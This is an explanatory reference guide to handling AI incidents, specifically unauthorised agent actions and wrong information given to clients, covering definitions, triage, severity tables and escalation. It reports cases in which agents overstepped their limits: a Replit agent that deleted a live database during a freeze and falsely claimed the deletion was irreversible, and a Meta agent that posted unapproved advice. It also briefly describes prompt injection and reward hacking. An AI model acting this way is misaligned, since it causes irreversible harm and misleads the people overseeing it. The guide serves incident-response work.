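# Responding to incidents in which an AI system acts without authorisation or gives clients wrong information

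## What an AI incident is and how it differs from an IT fault

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour causes harm or comes close to causing it. Such incidents have become more important because organisations now let AI systems send messages, change records, delete data and answer customers, often with nobody checking each step. Two kinds particularly matter to an organisation that uses AI rather than builds it. An *unauthorised action* is something an AI system sent, changed, deleted or bought without approval from a person entitled to give it. A *client-facing error* is a false or misleading statement, produced with AI, that reached a client, a court, a regulator or the public. As with any computer breakdown or break-in, someone has to confirm what happened, stop the harm, keep the evidence, find the cause, tell those affected and decide when the system may run again.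 Most of these steps have to be done differently when the system at fault is an AI.

Two invented cases illustrate the two kinds of incident. In the first, an accounting firm runs an AI assistant that can read its staff's mailboxes and document store. A manager asks it to get the Harcourt papers ready for Thursday's call with the client's new lender. The assistant collects nine files, two of which belong to another client with a similar name, finds the lender's address in an old email thread and sends the lender all nine. The manager had expected the assistant to put the files in a folder for review.

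In the second case, a customer asks the chatbot on a pension administrator's website what it costs to transfer a pension elsewhere. The chatbot answers £25, but the fee has been £150 since the spring. The website is up and the chatbot replies within two seconds, but other customers get the same wrong figure for eleven days, until one of them complains about an invoice.

### Agents, tool calls and context

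The accounting firm's assistant is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as email, databases or a command line. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) uses a definition from an international standard that is loose enough to almost include a thermostat: an agent is any automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals.

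A language model on its own produces only text. The software around it, called scaffolding, turns it into an agent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses the role of scaffolding in incidents. When the model's text has the form of a request to an outside program, the scaffolding runs the request and returns the reply to the model. Each such request, with its arguments and the reply, is a tool call. The Harcourt email took at least three: a search of the document store, a lookup in the mailbox, and a send command with an address and nine attachments.

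Context is all the text a model has as input when it produces an output. It includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message, retrieved documents and the replies to earlier tool calls. Only the context and the model's training shape the output. If the context includes an old thread with a lender's address but doesn't mention that a partner must sign off on outgoing client files, the firm's rule won't affect what the agent does, even if every employee knows it.

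### Three senses of "authorised"

An action by an AI system can be "authorised" in three senses. In a case like the Harcourt email, the first is that the agent's account had the technical right to send mail. The second is that the instructions from the user and the developer covered sending mail, and sending these files in particular. The third is that someone whom the organisation entitles to release client papers approved this release. After such an incident, somebody usually points out that the assistant had permission to send mail, which is true in the first sense but settles very little.

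The agent had the credentials to send the Harcourt email but not the approval. People will disagree about whether it had been instructed to, because "Get the papers ready" neither tells it to send them nor forbids it. Ezell and colleagues list unclear user intent among the ordinary causes of agent incidents. In many unauthorised actions, as in this one, the system was able to act, but nobody had clearly told it to and nobody had agreed. An instruction can also be clear without amounting to approval, as when a trainee tells the agent to delete a client's archive but has no right to give that instruction. Whether an action was unauthorised therefore depends on approval, while credentials and instructions help to explain how it came about.

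In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. Its central concept is a related term, the "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", which the guidance uses where NIST still wrote "AI" in the spring. In an SI control incident, one or more agents take significant *uninstructed* actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has set to define the task or maintain human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action.

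Suppose one of the Harcourt files contained hidden text telling any AI that read it to forward the folder, an attack known as prompt injection. Under the agencies' definition, which mentions adversaries, the attacker would have instructed the agent, so the agencies would not treat the action as the primary cause of a control incident, even though nobody at the firm had approved it. Whether an attacker instructed the agent matters for the investigation, but much less for the first hour of the response.

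### How official bodies define an AI incident

Bodies that have written definitions would disagree about whether both invented cases count, mainly because they set the bar for harm at different heights.

The OECD, whose definition Ezell and colleagues quote in full, sets it fairly high. An event is an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

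- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violation of human rights, or breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. The Harcourt email probably qualifies as an incident if the files hold personal data. Counting the pension fee as one would mean stretching "harm to property" to include an unexpected £125 charge.

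Japan's AI Safety Institute defines an AI incident as one in which an AI system's behaviour departs from ethical norms or safety standards in unexpected ways and exceeds the risk tolerance of society or of an organisation. The definition does not require any particular harm. Because each organisation sets its own threshold, the definition suits a firm writing an internal policy but makes comparison between firms difficult. The institute also notes that people often cannot tell at the time that an incident involves AI, because it first appears as a security alert and only later analysis points to the AI.

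The third definition comes from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, counts any event that undesirable or unexpected behaviour of an AI system brings about and that causes "immediate or potential harm to people or property". The word "potential" brings in near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not. For a firm's own plan this seems the most serviceable of the three. On the morning after the Harcourt email nobody knows whether the lender has opened the files, and staff who must establish harm before they may call something an incident will lose hours. (EU law's "serious incident" is a separate legal test, which decides only who has to report what.)

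Another approach, taken by NIST, is to ask what part the AI played. NIST's invitation to its workshop on AI incidents, held on 14 May 2026, described AI systems as "both targets and sources of risk". *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at the workshop, proposes two categories. In an *AI cybersecurity incident*, somebody attacks the AI, for example through prompt injection, theft of a model or poisoning of its training data. The working definition is the usual one in computer security, an occurrence that jeopardises confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority". In an *AI-induced incident*, the AI is the source of the harm, through misuse (a criminal gets help from a model) or malfunction. The paper's examples of malfunction include hallucinations, which are fluent statements with no basis in fact, and reward hacking, in which a system meets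 its goal as literally specified but defeats the goal's purpose.

Both invented cases look like malfunctions, but the Harcourt email would move into the other category if someone found hidden text in a file, and finding it may take days. The two categories work well for sorting closed cases, but using them on day one to decide which team responds would often send the case to the wrong people.

| Definition | What it requires | The Harcourt email | The wrong pension fee |
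|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, quoted by Ezell and colleagues | One of four listed harms | Probably, through the rights harm | Doubtful |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Unexpected departure from norms, beyond risk tolerance | Yes at most firms | Depends on the firm's tolerance |
| In-Q-Tel, in Brennen | Undesirable or unexpected behaviour with actual or potential harm | Yes | Yes |
| AI-induced incident, in Raunak and Cihon | Harm from AI use or malfunction | Yes, unless an attack caused it | Yes, if a customer lost by it |
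| SI control incident, in NIST, NSA and CISA | Significant uninstructed action against the operator's controls | Yes, unless an attack caused it | No |

### The standard response cycle

Most organisations with a security team already follow some version of an incident response cycle that NIST maintains. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (Special Publication 800-61, revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), follows the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Govern (set policy and roles), Identify (list the systems, data and risks) and Protect (put safeguards in place) take place mainly before an incident, while Detect, Respond and Recover deal with the incident itself. The team then uses what it learns to improve its preparation. Many practitioners still speak of four older phases: preparation; detection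 and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Containment here means stopping the harm from continuing or spreading before anyone knows the cause.

### Differences from an ordinary fault

**AI incidents often involve no attacker.** Brennen reports an analysis of 169 AI incidents in which 95% were unintentional, in the sense that no attacker took part. This is the best-known figure on the question, but it covers incidents from 1988 to 2021, before ChatGPT and before firms gave language models access to mailboxes. All of the incidents had appeared in the public media, which probably skews the sample, because a company has little reason to announce that its model was stolen, while people harmed by a discriminatory system talk about it.

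Newer counts are much larger, but they combine accidents, attacks and deliberate misuse. By March 2026 the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, held 1,366 distinct incidents drawn from 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) gives the Stanford AI Index totals as 149 incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The mix has probably shifted since 2021. In *RiskNet*, a dataset built from news reports in many languages, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that incidents kept rising in 2025 partly because of deepfake fraud, which is deliberate, and partly because autonomous agents were more widely used.

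A rising count of incidents also doesn't show that AI systems are getting worse. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that raw counts combine how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. It also notes that databases built from news favour acute, dramatic events reported in English. Such databases will rarely include an email to the wrong lender or a misquoted fee. Companies also have reasons not to disclose incidents, since a record of a product's failures is useful to a plaintiff as well as for safety. Slides from the AI Incident Database at NIST's workshop describe this tension as politically awkward. The share of incidents in a firm's own AI systems that involve no attacker is therefore unknown. When an agent misbehaves, a reasonable first guess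 is that there was no attacker, provided that someone checks.

**The AI system's credentials are valid.** An intruder tends to leave traces of getting in, such as failed logins, an unfamiliar device or a connection from the wrong country. The Harcourt email left no such traces because the firm itself had connected the assistant to the mailbox. A security analyst reading the mail log would see a manager's account sending attachments to a known contact. Depending on how the firm set up the account, the analyst may be unable to tell from the log whether the manager or the agent sent them. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), published by the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends recording the identity behind each action, human or machine.

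**The output may not repeat.** Engineers try to reproduce an ordinary software fault, because a bug that appears every time someone presses the same key is much easier to fix. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers, and in practice the context also differs. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that a model will generally not give exactly the same output even for the same input and system prompt, so it wants organisations to keep the raw output.

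An employee who tries the pension chatbot twice and sees no error has almost no evidence that it works. Suppose it gives the wrong fee in one conversation out of twenty. Someone who asks it ten times has about a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of never seeing the error, and needs about sixty tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If 300 customers have asked about the fee, about fifteen have the wrong figure in writing.

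**The cause can lie in several parts of the system.** The chatbot may have said £25 because the old price list is still in the collection of documents it searches. The search may have found the new list but cut it off above the line on transfers. The system prompt may require the model always to give a figure, or the model may have made the number up. More than one of these can be true at once, and different companies may own the parts.

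Ezell and colleagues give an example of an incident in which the model, the prompt and the order system all work as designed. A customer support agent normally looks up a buyer's order history before it answers, but at busy times the order system rejects the request, and the agent gives generic advice instead. Even a developer with full access to its own model can be unsure what caused an incident. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering after an update in April 2025, the company could say only that several changes, each apparently beneficial, might have combined to cause the problem. Brennen estimates that finding the cause can take weeks.

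**Engineers cannot simply patch a language model.** When they find a defect in ordinary code, they can correct the line, test it and release the fix, but a language model has no line saying £25 that they can correct. The pension administrator can reword the system prompt, delete the old price list, restrict what the chatbot may discuss or switch to another model. Each of these changes also affects many other conversations, sometimes for the worse. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok directed it to give a particular answer on one political topic, and it began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Most organisations that only use a model cannot retrain it, and retraining also has side effects.

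The model inside many business systems stays the same from one conversation to the next, but the documents, stored memory of earlier sessions and outside services around it change, and the supplier occasionally delivers a new version. These changes can undo a repair that worked last month. The Japan AI Safety Institute describes AI as updating itself while it runs, so that fixed countermeasures become outdated, but this is too strong as a general statement.

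**A statement can do harm while every system runs normally.** For eleven days, the pension administrator had no fault of the kind IT departments monitor. The legal definition of a cybersecurity incident that NIST uses covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, and violations of law or policy. A wrong fee fits, if at all, under "violation of law", which no monitoring tool checks for. The administrator learns of the error when a customer questions an invoice. Correcting the chatbot's answer from £25 to £150 then does not help customers who have already moved their pensions because of the lower figure.

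### Whether AI incidents need a process of their own

The case for leaving existing practice alone is stronger than AI specialists sometimes acknowledge. A sceptical head of IT would say of the Harcourt email that the firm let software send any file to any address without confirmation. Security specialists have for decades recommended least privilege, which means giving an account only the access its task needs. The sceptic would add that if the firm connected the assistant without a review, it failed at change management, the process of checking system changes before they go live. The new American guidance gives this view some support. It builds partly on 800-61, and least privilege is the first technical control that NIST, NSA and CISA list.

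There is also an organisational argument against a standalone process for AI incidents. In *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh (2026), a data and cybersecurity lawyer, writes that such a process would create burden and confusion in a large company, since the same event may also be a privacy breach or an intellectual property problem. Hengesbaugh recommends adding a sub-procedure for AI to the existing plan and using the leaders and communication channels that people have already rehearsed with.

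Critics object that existing guidance assumes an adversary and a stable system. James Perry, who heads incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, wrote in an abstract for the May workshop (NIST, 2026) that traditional methods "were not designed for the ephemeral, often unlogged" infrastructure of AI. The Japan AI Safety Institute finds two gaps in the standard cycle: responders cannot see why the system did what it did, and they cannot isolate the faulty part without shutting down the whole system. NIST acknowledges that its own publication has limits. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) told the workshop that the publication's guidance is for cybersecurity incidents and asked which examples would justify a revision.

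Even the guidance written specifically for AI focuses mainly on attacks. The Coalition for Secure AI lists "unexpected/harmful outputs" among its types of incident, but it gives unexpected actions by agents only one table row, under the name "Rogue Agentic AI". The example there is an agent that closes a curtain when the user says thanks. All six of its sample playbooks, which give step-by-step instructions for responding to an incident, concern attacks. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks incident response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, and it also frames them around security incidents. A firm that adopted this material unchanged would be well prepared for a poisoned database but would have no playbook for the Harcourt email.

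The two camps disagree less than they seem to about whether AI incidents need a separate process. Perry was speaking of attacks on AI, and his complaint was about investigative methods. The Japanese institute explicitly says that its scheme extends the existing cycle and does not replace it. Hengesbaugh wants companies to plan how they would capture prompts, agent memory and tool-call history before these are lost, which few ordinary IT plans cover. The camps still disagree about how much new content the existing process needs, and judging by the two invented cases, that seems to depend on the incident. Tighter access control would have prevented most of the damage in the Harcourt case, but it would not have helped with the pension fee, where the chatbot gave customers false information using only the access it needed.

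Of what NIST has published since its workshop, the October practices come closest to a procedure for incidents without an attacker. They cover agents that act without instruction, and give unauthorised communications with outsiders and unauthorised financial transactions as examples. But they are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies say only that the practices "may also apply" to organisations that deploy such agents. In a notice of 2 November, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST announced a report on the May discussions and listed the updating of 800-61 as future work. A week later NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems, including agents, with comments open until 18 December. The second of the two workstreams that Raunak and Cihon announced in May covers misuse and malfunction, but with particular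 attention to national security and public safety rather than mistakes such as a wrong pension fee. For now, an organisation that wants a procedure for incidents without an attacker has to write that part of its plan itself.

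## Confirming an incident and setting its severity

### How incidents come to light

People, rather than monitoring software, report an unusually large share of AI incidents. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined Microsoft's own incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers, customers and other people reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, against 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Some of the gap exists because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. The data are also almost three years old.

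Some of this reliance on people will probably last, because monitors can miss wrong answers. One monitor in the study raised an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service failed within an hour. It would count every wrong fee from the pension chatbot as a successful call. The study calls this kind of fault invalid inference, meaning that the model runs without error but returns a bad answer, and the reports of it often came from users. Most of the serious incidents in the study were outages, slow service or failed deployments, so an organisation worried mainly about false statements and unauthorised actions should expect to depend on people even more than Microsoft did.

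The people who first notice an incident may work outside the IT department or outside the organisation altogether. A manager may notice an odd message in the sent folder, or a lender may ask why it has another company's accounts. In litigation, the opposing lawyer may look up a case cited in a filing and be unable to find it. A journalist may call with a screenshot. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues write in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that when harm is spread thinly over many people, the organisations that build or run the system may be unable to detect it themselves, and they depend on reports from those affected, which range from bug reports to news stories.

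The Coalition for Secure AI asks for intake channels for internal reports, user complaints and vendor alerts. This list omits opposing lawyers and journalists, who will write to a partner or the press office. Partners and press staff need to know where to forward these messages the same day.

None of these people can be expected to know that an AI system was involved. The pension customer knows only that an invoice is £125 too high, and the lender sees an email from a manager. A special hotline for "AI incidents", or a form that begins by asking which model was at fault, would miss both reports. The form should ask what the person saw and when, and request a copy. Whoever receives it then finds out whether an AI system wrote the message or took the action. Great Circle's *when to declare an incident* (2026) recommends this division of work for incidents generally, in which the person reporting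 only raises the alarm and an expert on call decides whether it is an incident and how severe it is. Open intake sends some reports to the wrong team, but the rate seems tolerable. At Microsoft, teams had to reassign 14.3% of the AI incidents that people reported, against about 9% of those that monitors raised.

### Questions for the first fifteen minutes

Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow*, part of the company's open toolkit for governing agents, allows less than fifteen minutes for triage. In that time someone sets a severity level, picks a category and appoints the incident lead. Nobody will find the cause in fifteen minutes. Five questions matter more:

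1. **Is it still happening?** If the agent is still sending or deleting, stopping it comes before everything else on this list. AI Investigations' *First Hours*, a draft playbook for people with no AI background, puts only physical danger to someone ahead of this question.
2. **What did the system send, change, delete or buy?** The sent folder, the database's own audit log and the payment system hold the answer. The agent's account of events does not count as confirmation. In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, an event that Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, include among 487 publicly disclosed events. According to AI Investigations, the agent also told its user that the deletion could not be rolled back, which was false.
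3. **Who outside the organisation received it or relied on it?** Names are better than numbers at this stage, because somebody may have to telephone them.
4. **Can anyone reverse it, and until when?** Deleted email often stays in a trash folder for about thirty days, while a payment may clear the same afternoon.
5. **Could the same system be doing it elsewhere?** The assistant in one manager's mailbox probably runs in forty others with the same instructions. The old price list behind the chatbot may also feed the call centre's scripts.

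Sometimes the records do not show whether an action took effect. For example, an agent may request a payment and lose the connection before it receives a reply. Agent Axiom's *Incident Response Playbook for Agent Systems* recommends marking such a case "side effect unknown" and not blindly repeating the action, since a second attempt may pay the supplier twice.

Confirming that a statement was false takes a different kind of expert. An engineer can establish that the chatbot gave the fee as £25, but only whoever is responsible for the fee schedule can confirm that the fee was wrong. Asking the chatbot the same question again proves little, because it may not repeat the error.

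Some reports will be mistaken. AI Investigations asks responders to keep five provisional explanations open: the event did not happen as described, for instance because a person did what the report blames on the agent; the system malfunctioned; someone misused it or manipulated it from outside; the agent pursued a goal nobody gave it; or an operator made an error, such as granting wider permissions than intended. Responders do not need to choose between these during triage, but they do need to record the exact time the organisation became aware of the incident, because some legal deadlines run from that moment.

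### Declaring on suspicion and recording near misses

Declaring an incident means opening a record, putting someone in charge and starting the response. Ordinary IT practice strongly favours declaring early. Google's *Incident Response*, a chapter in its guidance on running reliable services, lists "Declare incidents early and often" among its basic principles. At PagerDuty, which sells alerting software, any employee may start the process, and *What is an Incident?* tells employees to start a response if they are unsure whether one is needed.

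A workable rule is to declare an AI incident if, after fifteen minutes, nobody can rule out at least one of the following: the output reached someone outside the organisation, the action caused an irreversible loss, or the problem is still going on. Agent Axiom would go further for agents and count any irreversible action taken without the required approval as an incident, whether or not it has done harm.

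False alarms do wear people out, but the Microsoft study found that only 6.6% of the AI incidents that people reported were false alarms, against 11.0% of those that monitors raised. Reports from the general public may well be less reliable than reports from cloud customers and engineers. Even so, a declaration that comes to nothing takes a few people an hour, and they can close it with a one-line note. The greater danger is that staff stop declaring incidents. Great Circle warns that this predictably happens when leaders try to drive down the number of incidents, and adds that a rising count may mean people have become more comfortable with the process.

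Near misses need a record too, and an organisation will have to keep its own. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries have long used such tracking to detect danger. Public data will not replace these records. Of the 92 events without an adversary in the registry that Kumar and colleagues compiled, 87 had caused real harm. They note that cases in which controls hold are seldom reported.

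*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues for easy reporting channels and for explicit routines that turn what staff notice into new tests, interface changes and guidance. In practice, staff need a form they can finish in two minutes that asks what the system tried to do, what stopped it, and whether the same thing could happen tomorrow. The second answer should distinguish a working control from luck. If the assistant could not send the Harcourt files because the firm had blocked outgoing attachments, a control worked. The firm was lucky if a manager happened to look at the screen in time, because a manager may not be watching next time.

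A near miss should get two severity grades, one for what happened and one for what would have happened if nothing had stopped it. The first determines the response that day, and the second determines how soon someone must fix the weakness.

### Published ways of classifying incidents

A classification scheme that assumes an attacker will have no category for many of the incidents that harm people. In the registry, a generative AI system itself acted in 336 of the 487 records. Someone suffered actual harm in 81 of those 336, and no attacker was involved in 34 of the 81, or about two-fifths. The registry contains only incidents that people chose to disclose, so it cannot give a failure rate, but that share is large enough that incidents without an attacker need a category.

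Security schemes focus on attackers because, as *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains, security work protects the AI system from malicious outsiders, while safety work protects outsiders from the system. A security report therefore needs more information about the attacker. This focus causes problems when an organisation has no other scheme for confirming incidents. The Coalition for Secure AI gives sensible general criteria for triage: severity, how far the damage extends (the "blast radius"), regulatory exposure, and the effect on patients or customers. But its detailed procedure starts with confirming that the event is a security incident and classifying it by type of AI attack. Under that procedure, the Harcourt email might qualify as "Rogue Agentic AI", but the pension fee probably would not qualify as an incident.

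*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) defines an AI security incident as a compromise "through AI-specific attack vectors", which excludes almost all accidents. But it usefully advises that severity should reflect what the system could have reached as well as what it is known to have done. It also summarises the scoring method in the *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. That method scores an incident from 1 to 4 on each of five kinds of impact and uses the highest score as the grade. The guide is for security incidents, but the scoring method doesn't require an attacker.

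Microsoft's scheme is the closest to one that an organisation using agents could adopt. It has four levels, P0 to P3, with response times from under an hour to under a week. One of its nine categories, "capability breach", covers an agent that performed an unauthorised action, but no category covers a false statement to a customer unless the statement was discriminatory. P0 applies when an agent has caused any harm to individuals or systems, however small, so a £125 overcharge could rank with a large leak of personal data. Odd behaviour with "no confirmed harm" is P2, which allows a day to respond. An analyst who read that definition literally might well choose P2 on the morning after the Harcourt email, before anybody had looked inside the attachments.

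Two schemes from outside AI security grade severity without considering whether there was an attacker. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts a four-level scale from an American military safety standard and grades an agent's failure by its effect on the work. A materially incorrect result is "critical", the second level, and a person must review it before anyone relies on it. PagerDuty's *Severity Levels* grades incidents mainly by whether customers can use the product, so it could underrate a chatbot that works but misquotes a fee.

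| Scheme | Basis of the grade | Does it handle an incident with no attacker? | The wrong pension fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Actual or potential harm | Yes | Top level if a customer lost money, but no suitable category |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Severity, spread, regulation, customer impact | Partly, for unexpected agent actions | Likely to fail the first check |
| Meghnagi and colleagues | Actions, possible access and several kinds of impact | No | Outside the definition |
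| OWASP | Highest of five impact scores | The scoring does, though the guide is about security | Depends on the score for reputation and finance |
| *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* | Effect on the work | Yes | Second of four levels |
| PagerDuty | Effect on use of the product | Yes | Fourth or fifth of five levels, unless someone calls for a full response |

Sidhu and colleagues list the lack of a standard classification as one of the field's unsolved problems. In the last column, the same £25 answer can be classed as an emergency or a routine ticket, which gives some idea of why a standard matters.

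### A four-level severity table

The table below is this reference's own synthesis, not a published standard. The rule of using the highest score comes from OWASP, and the idea of considering possible access comes from Meghnagi and colleagues. The levels have names rather than numbers because published scales run in opposite directions. The worst score is 4 in OWASP's scale and P0 in Microsoft's.

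| Criterion | Low | Moderate | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ongoing harm | Nothing took effect | Stopped but could recur, or a few new cases a day | New cases every hour | Accelerating, or nobody can stop it |
| Reversibility | Nothing to undo, or fully undone and checked | Staff know how to undo it | Only partly reversible | Irreversible, with serious loss |
| Outside parties affected | None | Up to ten, all identified | More than ten, or some unidentified | A large share of all clients, or danger to anyone's safety |
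| Sensitivity of data | No one saw data they should not | Routine internal data open to the wrong staff | Confidential or personal data open to people not entitled to it | Health, identity or bank data, or many clients' files, in outsiders' hands |
| Money | None | A manager may write it off | Above a manager's limit | Threatens the solvency of the organisation or a client |
| Legal exposure | None apparent | Complaint or refund | Probable breach of contract or confidence, or possible duty to notify | A court or regulator has received false information, or a licence is at stake |
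| **If the scope is unknown** | Treat as Moderate | Treat as High | Treat as Critical | Remains Critical |

The highest cell in the first six rows gives the starting level, because an average could make an incident with one disastrous answer and five harmless ones look minor. The last row then raises the result by one level until somebody has checked the records and can say how far the problem extends. Responders who are unsure between two cells should choose the higher one and debate it afterwards, which is PagerDuty's rule for ordinary incidents. Each organisation should replace the figures with its own, since losing ten clients would be a limited problem for a bank but could halve a small consultancy's business.

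Responders raise the severity level when an incident's scope is unknown because grading too low does more harm than grading too high. If the grade is too high, some people lose an evening and the lead lowers the level the next day. If it is too low, deleted items may be purged from the trash folder, a payment may clear and more customers may act on the wrong figure before anyone steps in. Assuming the worst imaginable case would be a mistake, though, because every incident would then start at Critical and the level would soon be meaningless. Responders need to consider only the harm that the system's access makes possible. An assistant with no connection to the payment system has not moved any money, even if its other actions are still unknown.

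Software also repeats its mistakes in a way people mostly don't. If one employee misreads a price list, a colleague can still give the next caller the right price, but a chatbot answers every customer using the same model, instructions and documents. Suppose it holds 100,000 conversations a month and gets 2% of them wrong, misinforming 2,000 people. If one in 500 of them notices and complains, the company receives four complaints. It can't tell from the first complaint alone whether the error is isolated. Estimating how many people were misinformed takes a look-back review, but the company has to set the severity level before that review is done.

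Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether one failure that affects many people should count as one incident or many. For a firm's own log, it is more practical to record one incident for each underlying fault, with the number of people affected in a separate field. If one fault produced fifteen wrong fees and each had its own ticket, each would look Moderate and staff could easily miss the pattern.

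### Four cases graded

In this version of the Harcourt case, the assistant writes to the lender and attaches all nine files but leaves the message in the drafts folder, where the manager finds it. Nothing took effect and nobody saw anything they should not have, so every row is Low, but the incident counts as Moderate until someone has searched the sent folders for similar messages. The search takes ten minutes and finds none, so the final grade is Low. The firm records a near miss with a potential grade of High.

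**An internal record overwritten and restored.** An agent tidying a supplier database replaces one supplier's delivery address with an old one. A clerk notices after three hours and restores the right address from the version history. The incident is at least Moderate, rather than Low, because the agent still has write access and could do it again. The starting level is High because the agent may have overwritten other records among the 6,000 without anyone noticing. The database's audit log shows no other changes, and no orders went out during the three hours, so the level falls to Moderate. It stays there until someone has dealt with the cause. If an order had gone to the old address, restoring the record would not have undone the harm.

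**A wrong fee quoted to one client.** The pension administrator receives its first complaint about the £25 quote. The one customer known to be affected is out of pocket by £125, which a manager can refund. Those facts alone would make the incident Moderate, but it is rated High until staff have searched the chatbot's conversations, because the chatbot has been talking to other clients for eleven days and they may have received wrong quotes without complaining. If the search finds no other wrong quotes, the incident drops to Moderate. If there are fifteen in all, it stays High because of the number of people affected, even though the total overcharge is only £1,875.

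**Client files emailed to strangers.** This is the original Harcourt email. The lender can promise to delete the other client's two files, but the firm cannot verify that it has, so the action is only partly reversible. Confidential data has reached someone not entitled to it, and the firm may have to notify the client or a regulator. Each of these points makes the incident High. Nobody yet knows whether the assistant has done the same for other managers, so the incident starts at Critical. If the mail log shows that this was the only such message, the level drops to High, unless one of the two files turns out to be a payroll with bank details.

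### A real grading: Meta, March 2026

Companies rarely disclose how they graded an AI incident, but one case became public when The Information obtained internal communications and an incident report from Meta. An engineer had used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum, and the agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, the colleague followed the advice, and unauthorised employees could access systems holding sensitive company and user data for nearly two hours. Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled".

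Meta graded the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest level, as ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* also reports. The table above gives the same result, High, because personal data was open to people not entitled to see it. The rating would have been Critical during the two hours when nobody could have known who had looked.

A severity grade based only on the agent's own action, an unapproved post on an internal forum, would have rated the Meta incident as minor. It would have missed the serious harm, which came when a colleague acted on the post. Kumar and colleagues keep a separate class for events in which a human acted on an AI system's output, and 31 of the 36 records in that class involved actual harm. It is less clear how much of the blame belongs to the agent. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* notes that Meta's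 internal report mentioned further, unspecified issues that contributed to the breach. The post also carried a label saying that an AI had written it, but the colleague followed the advice anyway.

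## Escalation inside the organisation and to the supplier

A severity level is useful only if it brings in people who can act on it, and after an AI incident some of those people work for other companies. Escalation means passing the incident to someone with more authority, knowledge or access. *Responding to AI Incidents* (2026), a set of slides from the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that an incident's category affects who responds, which plan they follow and which legal or contractual duties apply. If the accounting firm files the Harcourt email under "email sent in error", the privacy officer will probably deal with it, and staff may not think to call the engineer who could stop the same assistant in forty other mailboxes.

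### Who needs to know and what each person decides

The incident lead decides what happens next and who does it. Microsoft's security team writes on its blog that this person need not have the most technical knowledge, because the job is to combine what the experts report. Kumakaw's *Expect the unexpected*, a set of slides from Google's Trust & Safety team, uses the term "single-threaded owner", meaning someone with only one job. At the accounting firm, the lead might be the operations manager.

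The owner of the business process runs the work that the AI system supports. For the pension chatbot, this is the head of customer service, who decides whether customers can do without the chatbot for a day and what the call centre tells them meanwhile. The engineer who can change the AI system decides how to stop or repair it. Many organisations that only use AI have no such engineer and have to find one at the supplier.

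Several specialists make narrower decisions. The security team decides whether to treat the event as an attack. The privacy team establishes whether personal data is involved and whose it is. Lawyers work out which duties apply and what staff may admit in writing, and the communications team decides who speaks to the press.

The client relationship owner, the person the client would expect to hear from, decides who phones the client and in what order clients are told. The stakeholder lists in Mayer Brown's slides and OWASP's guide both omit this role. It matters in cases like the Harcourt email, which affects two clients, perhaps with a different partner looking after each. The second client could easily hear from the lender before it hears from its own accountant.

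Senior management makes the decisions that nobody else is authorised to make, such as accepting a large loss. Nelson and colleagues note that leadership may also retain the authority to shut down critical services.

In a small firm, one person will hold several of these roles. OWASP suggests a team of five to seven for organisations with fewer than 200 employees, with outside lawyers on call. It also recommends a contact list with two telephone numbers and a deputy for each person, and a second communication channel outside the organisation's own systems in case an intruder is reading its messages. A separate channel is also useful when the incident involves an assistant with access to mailboxes, because if the responders discuss the Harcourt email by email, their discussion can end up in the context of the system they are investigating.

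### The Coalition for Secure AI's responsibility matrix

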